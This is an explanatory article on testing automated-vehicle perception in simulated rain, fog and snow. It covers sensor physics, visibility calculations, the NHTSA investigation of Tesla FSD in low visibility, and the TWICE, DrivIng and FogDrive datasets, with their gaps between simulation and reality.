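# Simulating rain, fog and snow with digital twins to test self-driving perception

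## Why bad weather is hard to test and what a digital twin is

Automated vehicles detect other road users and the edges of the road mainly with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors, and the software that turns their signals into a list of objects and road features, form the vehicle's perception system. Rain, fog and snow degrade its performance. Dangerous weather is rare and can't be scheduled, so developers also test perception systems in simulated weather. Some build a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a particular real place, test or vehicle. Engineers make the twin from measurements so that they can compare it with the original. It is difficult to determine when passing a test in simulated bad weather is valid evidence that a perception system is safe on a real road.

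### The Tesla investigation

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). A driver must supervise FSD at all times. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation, describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

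On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its Tesla FSD investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty (2026) reported in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had six more incidents to review. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened this second phase.

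FSD relies on cameras alone; Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Cameras do badly in glare and fog, so Tesla added a function meant to detect when the images have become too poor and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in that function. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. There may have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

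In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, the agency asked for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare; for every test and simulation related to the alleged defect; and for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA largely excluded ordinary rain from the inquiry, on the ground that wipers can clear it. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight questions to 23 September. By early December 2026 the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, so the defect remains an allegation.

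### What rain, fog and snow do to each sensor

How strongly a water drop disturbs a beam depends mostly on the drop's size relative to the wavelength. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), and the lasers in most car lidars work at about 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives 24 to 77 gigahertz as the typical range for automotive radar. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. A typical fog droplet is about 10 micrometres across. It scatters light strongly because it is much larger than the wavelength of light, but it hardly affects the radar beam because it is about 400 times smaller than the radar wavelength.

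A camera depends on light from other sources, and fog scatters that light. Less light from an object reaches the lens, while more daylight and headlamp light enters it from other directions. The object looks dimmer behind a brighter grey haze, and a longer exposure does not help because it brightens both. Rain interferes more close to the camera, where drops on the lens or windscreen distort the image. At night, a wet road also reflects lamps. Snow hides lane markings and kerbs, and its white background removes the contrast that the software needs. Zhang and colleagues call the camera the one irreplaceable sensor, but also one of the most vulnerable in bad weather.

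Lidar works in the dark because it emits its own light. It sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo from a distant car may be too weak for the receiver to detect. Droplets and snowflakes near the vehicle can also return echoes, which create points in the output where no object exists. Many lidars let the user choose between the strongest echo of each pulse and the last one. Zhang and colleagues point out that as fog thickens, the last echo agrees better with a clear-weather measurement. The solid object is behind the fog, so its echo arrives later.

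Radar passes through fog almost unchanged. Rain weakens it more, because raindrops are millimetres wide and so comparable to the wavelength. At 25 millimetres of rain an hour, the level above which Zhang and colleagues count rain as heavy, a 77-gigahertz signal loses very roughly 10 decibels per kilometre. A signal that reflects off a car 100 metres away travels 200 metres in all and loses a little over a third of its power, but the radar can usually still detect the car. A film of water or wet snow on the cover in front of the antenna can weaken the signal more than the rain in the air does. Radar's main weakness, which has little to do with weather, is that it measures direction coarsely, so it is poor at separating a pedestrian from the parked car beside them.

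Because the three sensors fail in different ways, developers combine them so that one can compensate for another. A simulation therefore has to make the same drops affect all the sensors at once, each according to its own physics. If a program greys out the camera image but leaves the lidar data clean, the system can fall back on lidar in the test, but it may not be able to do so on a foggy road.

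### Visibility as a number

Engineers need to say how thick a fog is, and the usual measure is meteorological visibility, V: the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the horizon falls to 5 per cent of its original value. In uniform fog contrast falls exponentially with distance. If C₀ is the contrast close up, the contrast at distance x is

C(x) = C₀ · e^(−bx)

where b is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which the air removes light from a beam, per metre. Setting C(V)/C₀ to 0.05 and solving for V gives

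V = −ln(0.05)/b ≈ 3/b

A fog with an extinction coefficient b of 0.03 per metre has a visibility of 100 metres. A lidar pulse has to travel through the fog to an object and back, so if the fog attenuates the laser about as much as visible light, the echo from an object 50 metres away has 5 per cent of its clear-air strength.

The size of the drops matters as much as the amount of water. A drop much larger than the wavelength removes about twice as much light as its cross-section would block. For drops of a single diameter d, the extinction coefficient is b = 3W/(ρd), where W is the grams of water in each cubic metre of air and ρ is the density of water. With 0.1 grams of water per cubic metre in droplets of 10 micrometres, b is 0.03 per metre and visibility is 100 metres. With ten times as much water in raindrops of 1.5 millimetres, which is about right for heavy rain, b is only 0.002 per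 metre and visibility is about 1.5 kilometres. The air in a downpour is therefore far clearer than the air in a moderate fog, and a simulation that renders heavy rain as fog has the wrong mechanism. Much of the trouble in rain comes from drops on the sensor and spray behind lorries.

Visibility, V, does not fully describe a fog. Two fogs with a visibility of 100 metres can differ in droplet size, and therefore in how much laser light they scatter straight back to a lidar. A careful description of rain needs the drop size distribution, which is the number of drops of each diameter in a volume of air.

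### Why road testing is too slow

According to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected, precipitation falls 11 per cent of the time on average worldwide, and the risk of an accident in rain is 70 per cent higher than normal. In the United States more than 30,000 crashes a year happen on snowy or icy roads or during snow or sleet. Suitable test conditions are rarer than precipitation itself, because much of it is light and a test needs more than bad weather. Fog, for example, has to coincide with a stopped lorry or with a pedestrian in dark clothes at a bend, and each further condition makes the event rarer. Showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of such encounters.

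Natural weather also cannot be repeated. Fog thickens or lifts within minutes, and engineers cannot test new software in last month's snowstorm to compare it with the old version. Driving cars with unproven software towards real pedestrians in fog would be too dangerous in any case.

One response is not to drive in bad weather. A developer can exclude it from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which an automated driving system is designed. Operators of the University of Michigan's Mcity shuttle stopped the service when the windscreen wipers had to run continuously. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that General Motors prohibited the use of Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system, in rain, sleet, fog, ice or snow. By contrast, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA quotes the post and asks Tesla whether it is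 accurate.

A narrow domain reduces the testing problem but does not eliminate it, because weather changes during a journey. A vehicle that drives into a fog bank has to recognise that it is leaving its domain in time to stop or hand over to a driver, and this ability also has to be tested in fog.

### Digital twins and generic scenes

Many driving simulators offer generic virtual scenes, with an invented town, a choice of vehicles and a slider for fog. These scenes are easy to vary, and engineers can produce thousands of them. Engineers can judge whether a scene looks plausible, but they cannot compare it with a real recording because the town does not exist.

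A digital twin of a weather test is a software copy of a specific real test. To build one, engineers survey the road, record the paths of the vehicles and dummies, note the exact position of each sensor, and measure the weather during the real test. They then recreate these conditions in software and run a sensor model, a program that computes what a sensor would output in the virtual scene, including the effect of the weather. Finally, they compare the result with what the real sensor recorded. The TWICE dataset, for example, pairs track tests with laboratory copies of the same tests.

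People use the term "digital twin" loosely. A precise model of a real junction with fog set by a slider is a twin of the junction only, since a close match between the real and virtual buildings is no evidence that the fog is accurate. Even a full twin is validated only for the conditions its builders compared with reality. Agreement in drizzle at 30 kilometres an hour does not show that the twin will match a cloudburst on a motorway. Engineers who simulate heavier rain than they measured are extrapolating, although the ability to do this is much of the reason for building a twin.

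### How much of the vehicle is real

Simulated tests differ in how much of the actual vehicle they use. A software-in-the-loop test uses none of the vehicle's hardware. The perception software runs on an ordinary computer and receives simulated sensor data. These tests are the cheapest and the easiest to run in large numbers.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers feed signals from a simulation to real sensors or real vehicle computers. They may put a camera in front of a screen, or use a device that sends a radar an artificial echo, delayed to imitate a car at 60 metres. They may also bypass the sensor and feed data directly into the vehicle's computer. Because the test uses real hardware, it includes delays and processing limits that a desktop simulation can miss. Where the signal enters matters for weather, because if the data bypass a camera's lens, the simulation has to include the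 effect of any raindrops on it.

A vehicle-in-the-loop test runs a complete car on rollers or an empty track while a simulation supplies the other traffic. The test uses real brakes, steering and tyres without endangering pedestrians, who are simulated.

Tests also differ in whether the software's decisions affect the sensor data it receives next. In an open-loop test, engineers play a fixed sequence of sensor data and score the software's output, such as the distance at which it first reports a pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle brakes or steers in the virtual world, and the next frame reflects that action.

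Open-loop and closed-loop tests can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and starts to brake half a second later. On a dry road, decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 21 metres. On packed snow, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 46. The open-loop score is the detection distance, 30 metres in both cases, while the closed-loop test ends in a pass on the dry road and a collision on the snow. Closed-loop tests measure safety more directly, but they are harder to check against reality because once the virtual car brakes slightly earlier than the real one, the two recordings no longer show the same scene.

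### The simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a result in simulation and the result in the matching real situation. A system that passes in simulation but would fail in reality gives its developer false confidence, which can put a dangerous vehicle on the road. A false alarm, where the system fails in simulation but would have coped in reality, wastes engineers' time and can push the developer to make the system too cautious. An overly cautious system may brake needlessly, which is also a hazard. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and what it gave up in return.

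A small error is enough to cause either. An older convention defines visibility by a contrast of 2 per cent instead of 5, which gives V ≈ 3.9/b. The fog with b = 0.03 per metre then has a visibility of 130 metres instead of 100. An engineer who takes the figure of 130 from an old report and applies the 5 per cent formula will simulate a fog with b of about 0.023. An object 80 metres away keeps 16 per cent of its contrast in that simulation but only 9 per cent in the real fog. If the camera software needs 12 per cent, it passes the virtual test and fails on the road. The opposite mistake makes the virtual fog too thick and produces false alarms. The images would look convincing in both cases, so realistic images do not guarantee the correct test verdict (pass or fail) that a safety argument needs.

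How much the gap matters depends on how developers use the synthetic weather. One use is training, where developers add artificial rain or fog to the images a perception model learns from. The artificial weather doesn't have to be accurate as long as the trained model does better on real recordings from bad weather, which developers can measure directly.

Synthetic weather is also useful for finding faults. When a system misses a cyclist in virtual snow, engineers can look for the cause in the code or try to reproduce the failure on a test track. If it turns out to be a false alarm, they lose a few days. The simulation may also miss a real fault, which is unfortunate, but nobody has claimed on the basis of these tests that the system is free of faults.

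Proving safety is much more demanding, because the pass becomes the evidence. To use a pass in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk), a developer has to show that the virtual tests cover the weather in the operational design domain, and that a system that would fail in the real weather would also fail in the virtual one. If the developer trained the system on the same artificial fog used in the test, a pass may mean only that the system has learned patterns specific to that fog. Matched real tests help, but they need to include some that the system fails, because if it passes them all, even a simulator that passes everything will match the real results perfectly.

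## The TWICE dataset: track tests in rain and snow, copied in a laboratory

Few groups can run the same bad-weather test on a track and in a laboratory, because they need controllable weather at the track and equipment that can feed real sensors in the laboratory. The CARISSMA Institute of Automated Driving in Ingolstadt, Germany, has both. *TWICE Dataset* (Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of such tests. TWICE stands for "digital twin of test scenarios in a controlled environment". The researchers ran the tests outdoors by day, at night, in artificial rain and in snow, then repeated every test on a laboratory bench with the same camera and radar hardware.

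### A cyclist in the rain

Three of the eight TWICE scenarios follow protocols from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. In one, a car approaches a cyclist riding ahead of it in the same direction. If the car does not brake, the middle of its front end hits the bicycle. In the other two, the car approaches another car from behind. The other car is either standing still or starting to brake.

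The outdoor track is 215 metres long and 15 metres wide, plus an area of 60 by 70 metres for manoeuvres. The test car was an electric Smart ForTwo with a camera behind the windscreen, a 77-gigahertz radar in the front bumper and a lidar on the roof. The camera took 30 images a second with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. The radar had a range of up to 250 metres and took 13 measurements a second, while the lidar took 10.

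The rain came from sprinklers. The team measured drop sizes at one point among the sprinklers, in several configurations, and compared them with those of natural rainfall. Even a perfect laboratory copy of this test would reproduce sprinkler rain, which may differ from natural rain. The team does not describe any equipment for making snow, report any measurements of it, or say whether it was falling during the tests or only lying on the track. Falling snow affects a lidar quite differently from snow on the ground.

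To copy a test, engineers have to know where everything was at each moment. The test car carried an inertial measurement unit, which tracked its motion and gave its position with a resolution of one centimetre. Pedestrians, cyclists and the truck carried satellite receivers. When the other road user was a car, it was a second Smart with the same type of inertial unit.

In these tests, a car towed the Euro NCAP cyclist dummy. The team put the positioning unit in the car, so the dummy's recorded position depends on the car's. The satellite receivers lost their signal in some runs. The team filled these gaps by interpolation and listed the affected moments in a text file so users can leave them out.

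### The same test in the laboratory

For the laboratory version, the team rebuilt each test in CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. They copied every run with the towed cyclist twice, once with the towing car and once without it. The copy with the towing car matches the track test more closely, because that car was also in front of the real sensors.

The simulated pictures reached the vehicle's computer in two ways. In direct data injection, they travelled from the simulator by cable, without passing through a lens or an image sensor. In the over-the-air method, a real camera filmed the simulation on a high-resolution screen. IPG Automotive, which makes CarMaker, sells equipment for both methods and describes it in *Camera-in-the-Loop*.

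Filming a screen includes the effects of a real camera's lens, image sensor and electronics, but it distorted the picture so much that Novicki Neto and colleagues had to recalibrate the camera. In AutoSens' *Interview with Marc Haselhoff*, the test systems manager argues that a display can produce only a limited range of contrast, while injected values can cover everything that a camera meets in sunlight. He accepts that screens work surprisingly well for checking functions, but prefers injection for measuring performance and for approval tests. Limited contrast matters at night, for example, because a typical monitor still glows slightly where the picture should be black and cannot match the glare of a real headlamp.

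On the track, the camera looked through a wet windscreen, but neither laboratory method puts water on real glass. Drops can appear on the windscreen only if the simulator draws them, and Novicki Neto and colleagues describe no model that does this. They also don't explain how they matched CarMaker's rain to the drop sizes they had measured. The laboratory test is therefore a digital twin of the car's and cyclist's positions, but there is little evidence that it accurately reproduces the rain.

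### Artificial radar echoes

The radar in the Smart transmits a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has risen, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. An object moving towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency, and this shift gives the object's speed.

In the laboratory, the team mounted the radar at one end of an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves. At the other end were the antennas of a radar target simulator. This device picks up the radar's signal, changes it and sends it back, so that the radar measures an object that isn't there. For a car 60 metres away, the echo has to arrive 2 × 60 / (3 × 10⁸) seconds after transmission, or 400 nanoseconds. The device also has to set the strength of the echo. In clear air, the received power P follows

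P ∝ σ/R⁴

where R is the distance and σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects. Rain multiplies this by another factor, 10^(−2aR/10), where a is the loss in decibels per metre.

CarMaker sends the target simulator data about the cyclist or the car, but not about the raindrops between them and the radar. The diagram of the bench includes a radar model, where engineers could add the signal loss from rain, but Novicki Neto and colleagues do not describe doing this. Going by their account, the laboratory radar data labelled "rain" were recorded with no water on the radar or in the chamber.

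The missing signal loss in the air would be small on such a short track. In heavy rain, the echo from a car 60 metres away loses 1.2 decibels, or about 24 per cent of its power. Water on the bumper may matter more, and the spray and wet road can add reflections. The radar can report individual reflections (cluster mode) or combine them into a list of objects. Stray reflections from rain would be easier to see in cluster mode, because the radar may remove them before it lists the objects. The TWICE recordings include both modes, so researchers can check how much the sprinklers changed the real radar's output, but they cannot use the laboratory runs to test whether software copes with those changes.

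The bench had no lidar, so a system that combines camera, radar and lidar would receive rainy images, radar data without the effects of rain, and no lidar data. Leaving rain out of the radar data is acceptable for some tests because rain affects radar the least of the three sensors. The missing lidar is more serious because the laboratory copy cannot show how the combined system would respond to false lidar points from drops and snowflakes.

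### How the team labelled the recordings

To score a detector, researchers need to know where each object appears in each image. Novicki Neto and colleagues used the measured positions to place a three-dimensional box around the object, then calculated where the box's corners would fall in the image, given the camera's position and optical properties.

A small error in the camera's angle can spoil such a label. An image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, so a pedestrian half a metre wide covers about 17 pixels at 50 metres. An error of 0.2 degrees in the camera's direction moves the box sideways by about 6 pixels. Agreement between two boxes is usually measured by intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Here the error lowers it from 1 to about 0.5.

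The team checked the projected boxes against those from YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. They computed the intersection over union between the two sets of boxes and adjusted the object's measured position where necessary. This catches calibration errors but is less reliable in rain and snow, where YOLOv4 may miss an object or draw its box badly. Because the team adjusted some positions to agree better with YOLOv4, evaluations on TWICE may slightly favour that detector and others like it.

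The sensors recorded at different times, so the team matched each measurement to the nearest in time from each of the other sensors. With 13 radar measurements a second, the nearest one can be up to 38 milliseconds away. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers almost 40 centimetres in that time. This error is noticeable when comparing camera and radar positions, but harmless when deciding whether a detector saw the car.

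The sensor data and true positions are stored in the Open Simulation Interface format, an industry standard that simulation programs use to exchange such information. The boxes and time matching are stored in OpenLABEL, an industry standard for annotations. Since real and laboratory runs have the same structure, a researcher can run the same evaluation program on both. Novicki Neto and colleagues provide scripts that draw the boxes on the images, plot the radar data and convert the lidar data to a common format. The dataset takes up more than 280 gigabytes.

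### What the 289 runs cover

TWICE contains 289 runs, 135 from the track and 154 from the laboratory. The laboratory has 19 more because each run with the towed cyclist was copied twice. In total, the runs contain 221,495 camera images and last a little over two hours. The track runs account for 99,516 of the images, or about 55 minutes at 30 images a second, and last roughly 25 seconds on average. They were distributed as follows.

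| Scenario | Day | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a cyclist (Euro NCAP) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Approaching a braking car (Euro NCAP) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Approaching a stationary car (Euro NCAP) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Car moving away | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cyclist moving away | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Pedestrian moving away | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Truck moving away | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Approaching a truck standing across the road | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
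| Total | 40 | 42 | 36 | 17 |

In the four "moving away" scenarios, the test car stands still while the object starts in front of it and leaves. These runs help find the distance at which a detector loses an object in rain. They are less like real driving because a stationary car doesn't throw up spray or drive into raindrops. The test car stood still in half of the rain runs and in 13 of the 17 snow runs.

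The snow data are especially limited, with only one pedestrian run and no Euro NCAP scenarios. The dataset also has no rain runs with a truck and no fog runs. The institute can make fog in an indoor hall, and TH Ingolstadt's *Sensor simulation with a focus on weather conditions* describes plans for a rain simulator and a fog simulator, each 50 metres long. All the TWICE tests took place on one track, with one model of each sensor and very little traffic. Repeated runs of one scenario show how much the results vary, but six runs give almost no information about how often a system would fail on public roads.

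The recordings are also open-loop, meaning a detector's output cannot change how the car drives. A researcher could use them to test whether simulated rain shortens the distance at which a detector first picks up the cyclist as much as sprinkler rain does, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

### Earlier measurements at the same institute

Novicki Neto and colleagues offer their pairs for studying the simulation-to-reality gap but don't report a measurement of it. Members of the group had been working on such measurements for several years. In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) proposed building one scenario on a proving ground and copying it in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran the real and simulated videos through the same production object detector and compared its scores.

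A companion study shows how much the result can depend on the choice of score. In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues (2020) tested software that marks where in a camera image a car can safely drive. They parked a test car in the institute's indoor hall, facing a dummy cyclist and a soft model of an oncoming car. They varied the lighting, then filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to 20 metres. They then rebuilt the scene in CarMaker and ran the same software on the real and simulated images.

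They calculated two rates. The true positive rate is the share of free pixels that the software correctly marks as free, and the true negative rate is the share of occupied pixels that it correctly marks as occupied. The differences between the simulated and real results were:

| Condition | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Night | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Fog | 335.0% | 0.6% |

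The simulation did best in fog, as measured by the true negative rate. In thick fog the software marked nearly everything as occupied, both in the hall and in CarMaker, so it correctly marked nearly all the occupied pixels. The close agreement between the two is therefore very weak evidence of the virtual fog's quality.

The 335 per cent is harder to interpret. Reway and colleagues say they used the real result as the reference, but also that the software found no free space at all in some of the virtual images, which suggests that the simulated rate was lower than the real one. A rate below the reference can't differ from it by more than 100 per cent. It is more likely that they divided by the simulated rate, in which case the real rate was 4.35 times as high and the virtual fog was much too severe. If they did divide by the real rate, the simulation was too lenient by the same factor. They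 attribute the error to physical parameters missing from CarMaker's simple fog model, but they don't report how they set the density of the virtual fog, so it may also have been thicker than the fog in the hall.

The researchers concluded from the low errors by day and at night that the simulation could be sufficient for testing in those conditions, but the example images they describe give reason for caution. At night, the software marked an occupied area around the dummy cyclist in the hall but did not detect the cyclist in the simulation. By day, it detected a vehicle that wasn't there at the left kerb of the virtual road. A cyclist covers few pixels, so missing one barely changes a score averaged over the whole image, but it could change the test verdict from pass to fail. In the fog, the software missed both the cyclist and the oncoming car in reality and in simulation, so a test that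 required it to detect them would have reached the same verdict in both cases, despite the error of 335 per cent.

### What the paired tests show about rain

Poledna (2022), a master's thesis written by another of the TWICE authors before the dataset's release, compares how systems that combine data from several sensors perform on the institute's track and in its laboratory. Poledna tested two ways of combining the data. Low-level fusion merges the data at an early stage of processing, while high-level fusion merges the results that the software has already extracted from each sensor. With low-level fusion, the system did better in the laboratory than on the track by day, with a gap of 5.26 per cent, but worse in rain, with a gap of 20.59 per cent. With high-level fusion, it did worse in the laboratory in both conditions, with gaps of 23.99 per cent by day and 34.67 per cent in rain.

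The laboratory tests therefore understated how well both methods perform in rain. By day they slightly overstated the performance of low-level fusion, which produces false confidence. Low-level fusion had the smaller gap between laboratory and track results in both conditions, but its gap changed more between day and rain, by about 26 percentage points compared with 11 for the other method. If the percentages are comparable, the simulated rain harmed both systems more than the sprinklers did.

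Two further theses study the TWICE pairs. Novicki Neto's master's thesis, *Twice dataset* (2023), proposes a method for estimating the gap from them. Reway's doctoral thesis introduces a measure, G, that combines established perception scores into a single number regulators could use. Reway compared real drives with their laboratory copies by day, at night and in rain, and published more than two hours of the recordings as an open dataset.

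G was mostly positive, so the laboratory tests were usually pessimistic, as they were for Poledna in rain. Filming a screen consistently gave a smaller gap than injecting images by cable, which is evidence against Haselhoff's preference for injection, at least for this equipment. Filming probably had the advantage because the filmed images, like those from the track, had passed through a real lens and sensor. Better software models of the camera could reduce this advantage. Reway concludes that daytime tests may justifiably move to the laboratory, but that accurate tests in bad weather need better weather models. Real drives remain necessary until those models exist.

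A pessimistic simulator is more likely to raise false alarms than to pass a dangerous system. But G was only "predominantly" positive, and an average can hide the runs in which the simulation was too lenient. Pessimism can also come from something other than the weather. Suppose a detector finds a real cyclist in 90 per cent of dry images and 60 per cent of rainy ones. In the simulation, the cyclist looks a little artificial, and the detector finds it in 70 per cent of dry images and 58 per cent of rainy ones. The simulated result in rain is only 2 percentage points too pessimistic, but simulated rain lowers the detection rate by 12 points, while real rain lowers it by 30.

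If engineers then replace the cyclist with a more lifelike one, the simulated scores may rise to 90 per cent in dry weather and 78 per cent in rain. The images would look better, but the simulation would overstate performance in rain by 18 points. A developer who requires 70 per cent in rain would pass a detector that reaches only 60 per cent on the track.

Poledna's figures suggest that the institute's virtual rain had the opposite fault and was too harsh. In either case, engineers cannot separate an error in the rain from an error in the rest of the scene by comparing results in rain alone. They need dry and rainy results from both the track and the laboratory. TWICE provides all four for the three Euro NCAP scenarios and for the car, cyclist and pedestrian moving away, which makes it useful for judging simulated rain despite its small size. It would be more useful still if researchers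 outside the group repeated the measurements, because the people who made them also built the bench or worked on it.

### DrivIng: a longer road without the weather

A newer dataset from Ingolstadt, *DrivIng*, uses public roads instead of a short track. Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove a route of about 18 kilometres through the city, its suburbs and a stretch of motorway. They recorded about 105 minutes in all, by day, at dusk and at night. Their Audi carried a lidar and six cameras with a combined 360-degree view, but no radar. Human annotators drew about 1.2 million boxes around objects of 12 types, including cars, pedestrians and animals.

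The team then built a digital twin of the entire route in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It contains more than 1,200 hand-made buildings, 10,000 traffic signs and 20,000 other objects, all at their real coordinates. Users can run the recorded traffic through it in two ways. In kinematic replay, the program clears the road for every frame and places each vehicle and pedestrian exactly where the annotators marked it. This bypasses the simulator's physics and allows a frame-by-frame comparison of real and simulated sensor data. In interactive re-simulation, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths but can react, for example by giving way, so this mode can be used for closed-loop tests. Both modes replace each real vehicle with the one in CARLA's library that has the closest dimensions, so a van may look rather different in the twin.

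DrivIng offers far more varied scenes than TWICE, in which most runs contain a single object. But Rößle and colleagues did not record the route in rain, fog or snow. They also tested their detectors only on the real recordings, so they do not report how detector performance differs between simulation and reality, even in dry weather.

Rößle and colleagues' results show why repeated drives on an open road are harder to compare than track tests. They trained and tested a camera detector and a lidar detector separately for each time of day. On a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false detections, the camera detector scored 35.9 by day and 22.4 at night. The lidar detector fell from 79.3 to 66.1, although lidar does not need daylight. They attribute this to there being fewer objects nearby at night. The TWICE team could keep the objects on the track the same and change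 only the light or the rain.

Users of DrivIng can add rain to the virtual route with CARLA's rain settings. They would then have a twin of the road with generic weather, but no recording of the route in real rain to check it against. To make one, a team would have to drive the route again in the rain, measure the rain along the way and annotate the cars and pedestrians again, because they would be in different places.

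## FogDrive and the calculation of fog in camera and lidar data

DrivIng pairs a virtual road with a real one but has no bad weather. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) describe a dataset with fog at three chosen densities, but its towns, traffic and weather exist only in CARLA, so its scenes are generic and it is not a digital twin. They combined two widely used methods of calculating fog, one for camera images and one for lidar data.

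FogDrive has 666 scenes of about 20 seconds each, half by day and half at night, in six of CARLA's ready-made towns. Ten times a second, a virtual Tesla records images from four cameras, a lidar sweep and a radar measurement, which gives 132,996 frames. The dataset includes four versions of each camera image and lidar sweep, one in clear air and three in fog with a visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The vehicles are in the same places in all four, so any difference in a detector's scores comes from the fog.

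Panwar and colleagues call these densities calibrated. They set the attenuation coefficient, b, to 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre to match the three visibilities, and used the same value for the cameras and the lidar at each density. They did not compare the simulated fog with real fog, and they advise users to validate any finding on real measurements.

FogDrive's labels cover cars, trucks and vans, but not pedestrians or cyclists. To check the labels, the researchers compared the labelled boxes in 8,096 images with CARLA's record of which pixels belong to vehicles. The boxes covered more than 99 per cent of vehicles within about 40 metres, but only 72 per cent of those 70 to 100 metres away. About 95 per cent of the boxes contained a vehicle.

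### Fog in a camera image

The camera method uses Koschmieder's law, which follows from what happens to light on its way from an object to the lens. Over each short distance ds, the fog removes a fraction b·ds of the light and scatters some daylight into its path. If the fog is uniform and evenly lit, the brightness L changes as follows:

dL/ds = b(A − L)

Here A is the airlight, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. If J is the object's brightness in clear air, then at distance d the camera records

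I = J·e^(−bd) + A·(1 − e^(−bd))

The program applies this formula to every pixel. It takes J from the clear image and the exact distance d from a virtual depth camera.

Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road behind it has a brightness of 100. The airlight is 200 and the visibility is 50 metres. The pedestrian is 30 metres away, and we treat the road as being at the same distance. Then b is 0.06 and e^(−1.8) is 0.165. The coat's brightness rises to 170 and the road's to about 184, so the difference between them falls from 80 to 13, about 17 per cent of its original value.

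The formula is harder to apply to real photographs because the distances have to be estimated. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, found that one program for filling the gaps in lidar measurements placed the sky only 40 to 50 metres away. Fog calculated from those distances would leave the sky far too clear. They switched to a neural network that estimates distance from the image alone. It was less accurate for nearby objects but placed the sky kilometres away.

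### Fog in lidar data

In clear air, the power of the lidar echo from an object at distance d is

P = C·β₀/d²

where C depends on the laser and receiver, and β₀ on how strongly the surface reflects. Fog weakens the pulse by e^(−bd) in each direction, so the echo becomes

P = (C·β₀/d²)·e^(−2bd)

At FogDrive's three densities, the contrast and echo that remain, as shares of their clear-air values, are:

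| Visibility | Contrast at 30 m | Lidar echo at 30 m | Contrast at 60 m | Lidar echo at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 58% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| 100 m | 41% | 17% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 17% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.07% |

The droplets also send back an echo. The strength of the echo from distance r is proportional to β·e^(−2br)/r², where β is the backscattering coefficient, so most of the droplets' echo comes from the first few metres. If it is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar records a point in mid-air.

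Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, turned these equations into a program that adds fog to clear-weather lidar data. Panwar and colleagues ran it on the output of CARLA's lidar. The program processes each point as follows:

1. It calculates the distance d from the point's coordinates and reads the recorded intensity, i.
2. It multiplies i by e^(−2bd) to find the strength of the object's echo in fog.
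3. It works back from i to the strength of the pulse, using C = i·d²/β₀.
4. It calculates the fog's echo every 10 centimetres between the sensor and the object, allowing for the length of the pulse, and finds the maximum.
5. If the object's echo is stronger than this maximum, the point stays where it is and only its intensity falls.
6. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point along the same ray to the distance of the maximum. It multiplies that distance by a random factor between ½ and 2, because otherwise the false points would form a perfect ring around the car.

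Hahner and colleagues show a real lidar recording of a foggy road with a hill on the left and open ground on the right. False points appear only on the right, because on the left the echo from the hill is stronger than the fog's.

The program sets β to 0.046/V, where V is the visibility, and gives every surface the same β₀. Hahner and colleagues chose a value of β₀ that made the intensities resemble those from one model of lidar in real fog. They did not measure β₀.

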